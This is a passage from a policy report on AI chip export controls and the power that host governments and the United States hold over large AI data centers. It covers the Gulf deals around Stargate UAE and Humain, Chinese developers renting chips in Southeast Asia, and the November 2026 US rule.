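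The main argument for such conditions is that they can reach AI projects abroad even when no American company operates them, because those projects generally depend on American-designed chips. A host government with no AI safety law could also benefit if BIS shared the reports. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that the country that leads in supplying computing power will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. Her main concern is American leadership, but the same leverage could support safety rules.

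Safety conditions on chip exports would not apply to the 72% of AI computing capacity located in the United States, because a sale within the country is not an export. Developers could therefore avoid the conditions by training there. Exports to Norway and most other close allies currently need no licence either. Unless BIS extended the licence requirement to allies, as the Diffusion Rule did in principle, the conditions would mainly bind countries that the United States already distrusts.

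Safety conditions on chip exports might not last long. American policy on chips abroad changed course several times between January 2025 and November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without first asking for public comments, as it did that November (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so it can add or remove safety conditions quickly. Congress also gave BIS its powers for national security and foreign policy. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would fit that purpose better than testing whether it deceives its users.

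Enforcement capacity is an even bigger problem. BIS has failed to stop large-scale chip smuggling, even though inspectors can count chips. Judging a model's test results is harder, so BIS would probably have to rely on an AI safety institute. Falling computing requirements would add to the work. Egan estimates that the computing needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about an eighth as much in two years and would fall below a fixed reporting threshold.

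Strict conditions could also lead buyers to choose Chinese chips. Egan notes that China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry and that even close American allies have called for alternatives to American computing. Huawei's site at Horinger already has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month if they worked as efficiently as H100s. China could therefore equip a medium-sized site abroad, but each chip it exported would be one fewer for its own developers, who are short of them. For now, a buyer that wants 140,000 leading chips quickly has little choice but to accept American terms. Reporting and security requirements would probably not drive such buyers away, since large operators already keep most of the records and want to prevent theft. Requiring developers to hand over unreleased models to American evaluators would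 give them and foreign governments a much stronger reason to pay for an alternative.

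## The Gulf agreements and who holds power over those sites

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the land, energy and money for very large AI data centers, but they depend on American chips. In their deals with American companies and the US government, they have negotiated chip supply, ownership, operation and security together. These deals are the best available evidence of what a host government can get when it has a lot to offer.

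### The framework of May 2025

President Trump announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The two governments have released summaries but apparently not the agreement itself. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four short paragraphs long. It commits the United States to closer technology cooperation, including a 1 GW data center within a planned 5 GW cluster that would meet American security standards. A joint working group would monitor progress.

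According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised in return to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, to stop chips from reaching third countries. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. Based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, $38 billion per gigawatt, matching the full 5 GW would cost about $190 billion.

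G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the 5 GW campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing capacity, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

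Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 GW could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. That is about 5.7 million H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025.

The official statements did not say how many chips the UAE would get. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes the widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. About 100,000 of these would reportedly go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

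### Stargate UAE and its first 200 MW

A week after the framework, OpenAI and five partners announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised 200 MW in 2026, along with Emirati investment in the company's American sites. G42 builds the data center, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides cybersecurity and network connections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. The fifth partner is the Japanese investor SoftBank.

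The chips arrived more slowly than the reported rate of 500,000 a year. The Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class systems in November 2025, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The Emirati ambassador to Washington confirmed the first delivery in May 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that by early December, G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test their power, cooling and equipment before regular use.

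### Humain and the Saudi projects

Saudi Arabia's projects center on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two deals that Humain made in May 2025.

Amazon and Humain agreed to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the cloud service on its own servers and Humain would build language models. Nvidia separately agreed to supply chips for data centers that Humain would run itself. The first delivery would be 18,000 GB300 chips for a planned 500 MW site. Heim's estimate implies about 2 kW per chip, so these chips would use only about 7% of the site's planned power.

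Humain's longer-term target is 6.6 GW. In September 2026 the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said its plans were on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). At Epoch's typical cost, $2.5 billion would pay for about 1% of the 6.6 GW.

In October 2025, Chavez found no Saudi counterpart to the US-UAE framework. The next month, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI, and the Commerce Department also approved up to 35,000 GB300-class chips for Humain.

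### Who owns, runs and checks the sites

Chavez used public sources to compare four Gulf deals, including an earlier one between Microsoft and G42. The table shows his findings as of October 2025. The information on Stargate UAE's operators comes from Digital Watch.

| Deal | Owner of the site | Operator | Chips from | Checks | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 | G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud, G42 the building | Microsoft | Joint committee of the two companies, US licence conditions | Text of their agreement |
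| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle run the AI systems, G42 the building | Nvidia | Expected under US licences: logs, audits, US inspections | Detailed security and operating terms |
| Amazon–Humain | Unclear | Amazon runs the cloud | Amazon | Ordinary US export controls | Ownership shares, who runs the building |
| Nvidia–Humain | Humain | Humain | Nvidia | Expected under US licences: logs, audits, US inspections | Size of the investment, licence terms |

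Microsoft and G42 have the most developed arrangement. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the two companies, though both governments helped draft it. It requires them to follow American export law and prevent diversion of the technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance quarterly, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers.

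In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the Emirati ambassador promises regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments" for the larger campus. He does not name the auditors or say which records they could see.

In February 2026, G42 announced a monitoring system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The company also plans to use cryptography to track computing use down to individual tokens. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, praised the plan at a congressional hearing as a possible model for other large companies and stressed that it was voluntary. G42 has not explained in detail how the tracking would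 work.

Where American staff work matters as much as these formal checks. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI's engineers will know what the chips are computing, and the US government can give OpenAI orders. At a site that Humain owns and runs, the US government would depend on licence conditions and inspections. Chavez warns that export licences give the United States little ongoing information about how foreign operators use the chips, and that a host's control of the physical site may in the end override American influence.

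### The BIS rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the UAE from two restricted export-control groups and added it to Country Group A:5, which includes many close American partners (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) cites the UAE's support for US operations in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion as reasons for the change.

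Moving to A:5 would normally have freed the whole country from the chip licences that BIS enforces. BIS made an exception and kept the licence requirement for the UAE, except where the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

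Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Anthropic, for example, would have to apply before it could import chips into the UAE without a license. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep them, the two must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule does not define the term, but Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean companies headquartered in the US. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.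 Another option was creating a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment.

If G42 became American, the United States would have nationality jurisdiction over the campus's owner as well as its main operators. The UAE's authority would then rest almost entirely on the campus being in its territory. If the approval lapsed instead, G42 could probably keep using the chips it had already imported, but it would need a licence for more.

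The rule also reduces American control in one respect, because BIS can no longer attach licence conditions to chip shipments for the eight American companies and the Emirati government. Their approvals have no expiry date, but BIS can still remove a recipient from the list, and its controls on particular end users and uses still apply.

BIS says it has export control officers in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The rule does not assign these officers to examine training runs.

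### Iranian strikes and the redesign of the campus

Iran has shown that a hostile neighbor can also have physical power over a data center. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

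In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said the 5 GW would probably go to a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Sources also mentioned missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Work on the first gigawatt would continue with some added protection. G42 said the campus was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the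 government was to approving a new design.

A missile strike can stop a training run, but it does not let the attacker see what the developer was training. The developer can resume from a checkpoint elsewhere, as it could after a shutdown order, but the owner may lose the chips and the building, which an ordinary shutdown would leave intact. Iran can also influence the choice of site without attacking again, since a developer planning a nine-week run may prefer somewhere missiles are unlikely to hit.

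Spreading the campus across the UAE would leave the same government with territorial authority over all of it. The sites could still share a training run over fast links. But inspectors would have more places to visit, and satellites would reveal less about any sites built underground, although those sites would still have to release heat.

### Training or serving users

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model at these Gulf sites. Stargate UAE cannot have hosted a full run yet, because its first 200 MW was only entering commissioning in December 2026.

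The campus's announced purpose is mostly to serve users. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that American companies could use it to provide fast services to nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 km. That proximity would matter little if the campus were mainly for training. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* quotes a promise of "low latency inferencing", and a G42 press release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* describes the whole campus in similar terms. OpenAI's announcement does not mention training runs.

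The Saudi plans mention training more explicitly. Chavez says Amazon's AI Zone is meant for large-scale training as well as running models, and Saudi officials said the Nvidia chips would be used to train national AI models. But a national model need not be a frontier model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, which it released in 2023, on chips rented from Amazon, using about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate, or 4% of 10^26.

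The sites could still host frontier training later. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE holds 100,000 chips that are each as fast as a B200, then at 40% utilization it can perform

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. With only the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025, the same run would take about 37 days. Humain's first 18,000 would need about ten weeks.

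A site that officially serves users could also take part in a training run based elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI could generate attempts for reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi and update the model in Texas, though there is no sign that it plans to. The work in Abu Dhabi would look much like answering users, so the UAE might not know it was hosting part of a frontier run.

### What each side can withhold

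The UAE's main bargaining strengths are energy, speed and capital. It controls the land and power lines, so it could shut down the chips at any time. The first 200 MW would hold the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s, or 13% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could probably absorb the loss of that capacity. The full gigawatt would equal about two-thirds of OpenAI's estimated 2025 total, so losing it would hurt much more, unless the company's computing capacity had grown several times over by then.

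The UAE's investments may give it influence beyond its own sites. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI in November 2026. Chavez worries that companies might change their behavior on governance or human rights to keep such funding, and that foreign capital could sway American export decisions.

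Democrats in Congress have raised a related concern about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, which bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. Months later, the US approved AI chip exports to the UAE. Helberg denied that the two were connected, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct.

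The United States can withhold chips, and American companies run the AI systems at Stargate UAE. The United States is also a major source of the UAE's military support, which matters more now that Iran has threatened the campus. G42's record suggests that this gives Washington the stronger position. To obtain American technology, the company removed its Huawei equipment, accepted Microsoft's terms and offered to let American officials monitor its chips, but it still has only nine months of licence-free access.

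The UAE has also weakened its position by ruling out Huawei, the obvious alternative to American suppliers. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes the ambassador as saying of American technology, "We are not hedging." The UAE would have more bargaining power if it could credibly turn to Huawei, although China has few chips to spare.

But in return, the July rule lets Emirati government agencies import any number of chips without a licence, even after April 2027. They would probably have to run any large cluster themselves, because the approval excludes contractors and state-owned companies.

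The UAE gains leverage after the chips are delivered, as foreign companies install more equipment and serve more customers from there. If the UAE seized the chips, it would lose access to new ones and perhaps American protection, so a dispute over prices, taxes or access to data is more likely than a seizure.

### The arguments over the deals

Supporters mainly argue that if American companies do not build in the Gulf, Chinese companies will. They also value the region's money and energy. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, said he could not see how to win the AI race without such partners. Cisco is a partner in Stargate UAE, so he has a conflict of interest.

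White House AI adviser David Sacks argued in 2025 that a security agreement with a "trust but verify" approach would easily solve the problem of smuggling. He wrote that AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National (2025). This is a reasonable point about counting chips, but it does not address remote use by Chinese customers.

Some critics doubt that BIS can enforce the rules. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) pointed out that the bureau gave G42 licence-free access despite allegations that the company had passed technology to China, while the bureau's chief said enforcement was understaffed. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China.

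Chavez worries that a site may gradually outgrow the conditions under which officials approved it. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips and add a few thousand at a time, then more power and another building. Each change could be legal, yet officials would never review the larger site as a whole. The July rule makes this easier for the companies on the list, because they no longer apply for licences as they expand.

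Other critics objected to the location itself. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer feared that the deal would undermine AI development in the United States. The UAE's promise to match its data centers with American ones partly addresses his concern. In a *Washington Post* article that The National (2025) quoted in July 2025, Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called sending so many chips to a conflict-prone region "a major unforced error." Iran's attacks on the Amazon sites eight months later support their warning, although the UAE's plans to disperse and protect the campus may reduce the danger.

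### Whether either government has a say over model safety

None of the published documents gives either government a right to test a model, set safety conditions on a training run or stop a run because the model is dangerous. The specific commitments in the official summaries of the framework concern investment, security and access, although the summaries also use phrases such as "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The July rule sets no requirements for the models that companies train or run on the chips.

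The agreement between Microsoft and G42 may contain the closest thing to a safety clause. The UAE Embassy says the agreement sets binding standards for "responsible AI" as well as cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The companies have not released the text, so it is unclear whether those standards require tests for dangerous capabilities or only rule out certain uses. The standards appear to apply only to Microsoft's systems inside G42's data centers, and the companies enforce them against each other.

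G42's monitoring system is meant for export compliance, but its usage records could also aid safety by helping officials spot a large training run. Officials would still need other powers to test the model or order changes. It is also unclear whether the system will cover the machines that OpenAI and Oracle operate at Stargate UAE.

The UAE has accepted intrusive American conditions before. In 2009, it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in exchange for American nuclear technology. American customs officers already inspect passengers in Abu Dhabi before flights to the United States. The two governments could similarly agree to let evaluators examine large training runs at the campus, and the UAE could ask for its own experts to take part.

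G42's next approval would be a convenient time to add such terms, because the company needs an answer by April 2027. But terms that bound only G42 would not cover OpenAI, the developer most likely to train a frontier model at Stargate UAE. OpenAI has its own approval, which has no expiry date.

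## Asian host countries and the training of Chinese models

At Stargate UAE, American companies will run the AI systems. Southeast Asia also has large data centers full of American chips, but many of the customers there are Chinese. Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the region's market for rented computing. A Beijing developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is subject to Chinese law, uses Malaysian land and electricity, and depends on American export policy.

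### Evidence that Chinese developers train there

The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips abroad. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* called such rentals "perfectly legal" in Thailand or Malaysia. It also reported that the enforcement arm of the US Bureau of Industry and Security was listing the countries where Chinese firms rented the chips.

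The Financial Times made the most direct claim about training when it reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to a summary on techwormom.pages.dev, *Chinese tech giants move AI training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, who said the companies leased chips from foreign-owned data centers in Singapore and Malaysia.

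Other reports name operators or chips. The Wall Street Journal covered deals for ByteDance and for INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) repeats a New York Times report about Alibaba, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting on Tencent. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* is about Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models.

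| Developer | Host | Operator | Chips | Reported use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Singapore, Malaysia | Not named | Number not given | Training their latest models | Financial Times, unnamed people |
| Alibaba | Malaysia | Speedmatrix, at a YTL site in Johor | Number not given | Unclear | New York Times, via Tan |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s (planned) | AI research outside China | Wall Street Journal, unnamed people |
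| INF Tech | Indonesia | Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Training models for finance and science | Wall Street Journal |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale | 6,000 GB300s (planned) | Unclear | Financial Times, unnamed people, via AIAIAI.FYI |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | Not named | Blackwell chips for $150 million (canceled) | Unclear | The Information, two unnamed people |

Chinese developers have therefore likely trained models in the region, but none of these reports links a specific released model to a specific building. The evidence for Thailand is the weakest, because it shows only that renting there was legal and that a blacklisted chip company had a Thai unit.

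The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. Their company, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers there, and the engineers planned to take the finished model's weights home. Malaysian customs officers could have seized the drives, but they would have had no obvious reason to.

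One of the best-documented rentals is in Norway, where the British company Nscale rented American chips to Spring, a Singapore company. Nscale named Spring as a major customer in its filing for a US stock market listing. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance and supplied 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. It is unclear whether ByteDance used the chips for training.

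Most of these deals are too small for the largest runs. At 40% utilization, Tencent's 6,000 chips would take about seven months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance would take five weeks. But Chinese developers have produced strong models with much less compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual estimate, training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Tencent's 6,000 chips could perform in under a week.

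### Malaysia's controls on chips

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that importing the chips still requires no permit. The permit rule is meant to ensure trade compliance. If a Chinese developer rents chips that stay in Johor, nobody has to apply for a permit, whatever model the developer trains.

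The lack of an import permit also makes the export permit harder to enforce. Officials have no licence records showing how many chips each company should have, so they must rely on customs declarations, company records and visits.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023, has tested this system. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, put its own servers in rented data centers.

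Malaysian officials had visited those data centers. After some suggested that the visits had cleared the company, the trade ministry said on November 13, 2026 that they were routine monitoring and cleared nobody. The ministry was also reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported chips. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. The report does not prove that the chips came through Malaysia, but it shows why counting chips on a single visit is not enough.

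The Malaysian government also urged Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). The request suggests that officials thought the American supplier might know more than they did about a company operating in Malaysia.

Malaysia also agreed, in a trade deal signed with the United States in October 2025, to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. The US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs behind that deal in February 2026, which weakened Malaysia's incentive to keep its promise. But the United States remains Malaysia's largest foreign investor. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 38 billion from China.

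### Singapore's rationing and fraud charges

Singapore has little land and generates almost all its electricity from imported gas. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a consortium of the data center company AirTrunk and ByteDance. A second competition, which opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW and required applicants to get at least half their power from green sources.

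Singapore's government aimed to save energy, limit emissions and get the most economic benefit from scarce data center capacity. Its capacity limits still affect training. The average award in the first competition was 20 MW, enough to power about 10,000 B200s, which would take around four months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Singapore's AI safety institute could have advised on conditions for large training runs, but the government did not make model testing a criterion in either competition.

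Singapore has used ordinary criminal law against suspected chip smugglers. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The suppliers had sent servers worth about $390 million to Singapore, and the servers then went on to Malaysia. The government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can punish people who deceive suppliers. The charges concern what the men told the suppliers, so similar charges would not apply to an operator that openly rented its chips to a Chinese developer.

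### Power and water in Johor

Singapore's limits helped push new construction into Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data center proposals, and within months rejected about 30% of them, mainly over power and water. In November 2025, a state official said Johor had stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers because they used too much water. But the tiers measure how well a site copes with equipment failures. Large commercial sites are usually Tier 3 or higher, so the ban probably affected few AI projects.

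Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. They average 200 MW each, about the size of the Norwegian example, although the Malaysian figure probably includes cooling. Only 55 were operating, according to The Business Times. The approved total exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's record electricity demand in 2024, which was about 20,000 MW, so the power company and water authorities will strongly influence which projects go ahead.

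Johor has the same kinds of power over data centers that American utilities and counties have. It can refuse a building or make it wait for water, but it bases these decisions on resources, and its committee does not examine which models the tenants will train.

### After the November 2026 rule

The American rule of November 19, 2026 required licences for chips for data centers with large Chinese customers and for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Malaysia chose to cooperate, and the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 projects once he had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI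 chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies a few days later, Malaysia's investment agency agreed to advise every operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. By December 3, the data center company DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

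Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by US companies go only to the United States. But he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The conditions he described do not match the November rule, which limits who can receive and use advanced chips in Malaysia. He may have been describing a different part of the trade talks, so his speech is weak evidence that Malaysia will resist the rule.

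Asian data centers are now trying to sell their capacity to American buyers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The hourly price of a B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The fall is small, and AI shares were also dropping that month, so the rule may not be the only cause. If American developers take over the capacity, Malaysia will host the same chips, but the United States will gain authority over the people using them.

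Future construction may suffer more. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. An unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data center project, said that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, about half of it for Chinese clients. This is one person's estimate for the whole region, but it suggests that an American rule could cancel more construction than Johor's committee has.

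### The Moonshot estimate

Moonshot gave up its $150 million Indonesian deal in the week the United States announced the rule. At $7.72 per chip-hour, Moonshot could have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year with that money. If a B300 is at least as fast as a B200, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, roughly twenty times the compute used to train Kimi K2. A long contract would normally be cheaper per chip-hour, so the deal would probably have provided more compute than this.

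The company usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This estimate comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who may have had an interest in making the rule look more or less effective than it is.

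If computing alone set the pace, the estimate would imply that Moonshot gets about half of its computing abroad, because by the earlier formula, losing half of the available computing doubles the time a job takes. Research and data also take time, so the true share could be higher.

The estimate also assumes that access is lost entirely, which may not happen. BIS can grant licences case by case. Moonshot has asked about European data centers, mainly for serving users but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had also signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips.

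In July, Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, a model much larger than its predecessor, and wanted more Blackwell chips for it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

Its competitor Z.AI may also have to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, until the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the chip rule, according to one of the unnamed sources. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. It will be hard to tell how much of any delay the rule caused.

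Even so, an extra six months would be a far longer delay than the roughly two weeks one host could cause by shutting down a fifth of a run's computing. Evaluators could use the time to prepare, but the rule gives nobody the right to test the finished model.

### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan, South Korea and India are also building large AI data centers, mostly for domestic or American companies. These are some of the projects that companies announced in 2025 and early 2026:

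| Country | Project | Who owns or runs it | Announced purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Sakai, 150 MW at first | SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | AI services for businesses and SoftBank's own models |
| South Korea | Ulsan, 100 MW by 2029 | SK Group and Amazon | AI cloud services |
| South Korea | Two Stargate sites, 20 MW each at first | Samsung and SK, in partnership with OpenAI | AI computing for OpenAI and Korean users |
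| India | Visakhapatnam, about 1 GW | Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel | Google's AI and cloud services |
| India | HyperVault, 100 MW at first | Tata Consultancy Services, with OpenAI as a customer | Running OpenAI's models inside India |

None of these announcements commits an American developer to training a frontier model in the three countries. They mostly promise services for local users and businesses. The full contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether any of the governments could see what the chips are computing.

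A Korean developer could be the first to train a frontier model in one of these countries. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips over several years, including 60,000 for the internet company Naver. If Naver put its 60,000 chips in one place and each was as fast as a B200, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. South Korea would have both territorial and nationality jurisdiction over a training run there by Naver, a much stronger position than Malaysia has over Alibaba's training. The United States could still refuse to supply more chips.

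South Korea also has the strongest AI law of the three. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Officials can inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The operator of a 100 MW site could earn that much from its chips in roughly five minutes. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

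Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act contains no penalties. India has voluntary AI guidelines instead of a general AI law. Under its Information Technology Act, officials can order people to help decrypt data in the interests of national security, and anyone who refuses can go to prison for up to seven years. This power might help the government obtain a model's weights, but it does not entitle officials to demand a safety test.

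Japan has also hosted computing for a Chinese developer. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection was installing in Osaka. That is about 45 times the threshold in the November rule, so if the deal is still in place, Datasection will need an American licence by February 17, 2027 to keep serving Tencent. Japan, a close American ally, needs no licence for ordinary chip imports, but the restriction on Chinese customers applies there too.

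### How far hosts could decide who computes

The Southeast Asian governments mostly controlled which data centers were built and which chips could leave their countries. The US government largely determined whether Chinese developers could use the chips, allowing it for four years and then restricting it. But several facts suggest that host governments have some say over who trains models on their territory.

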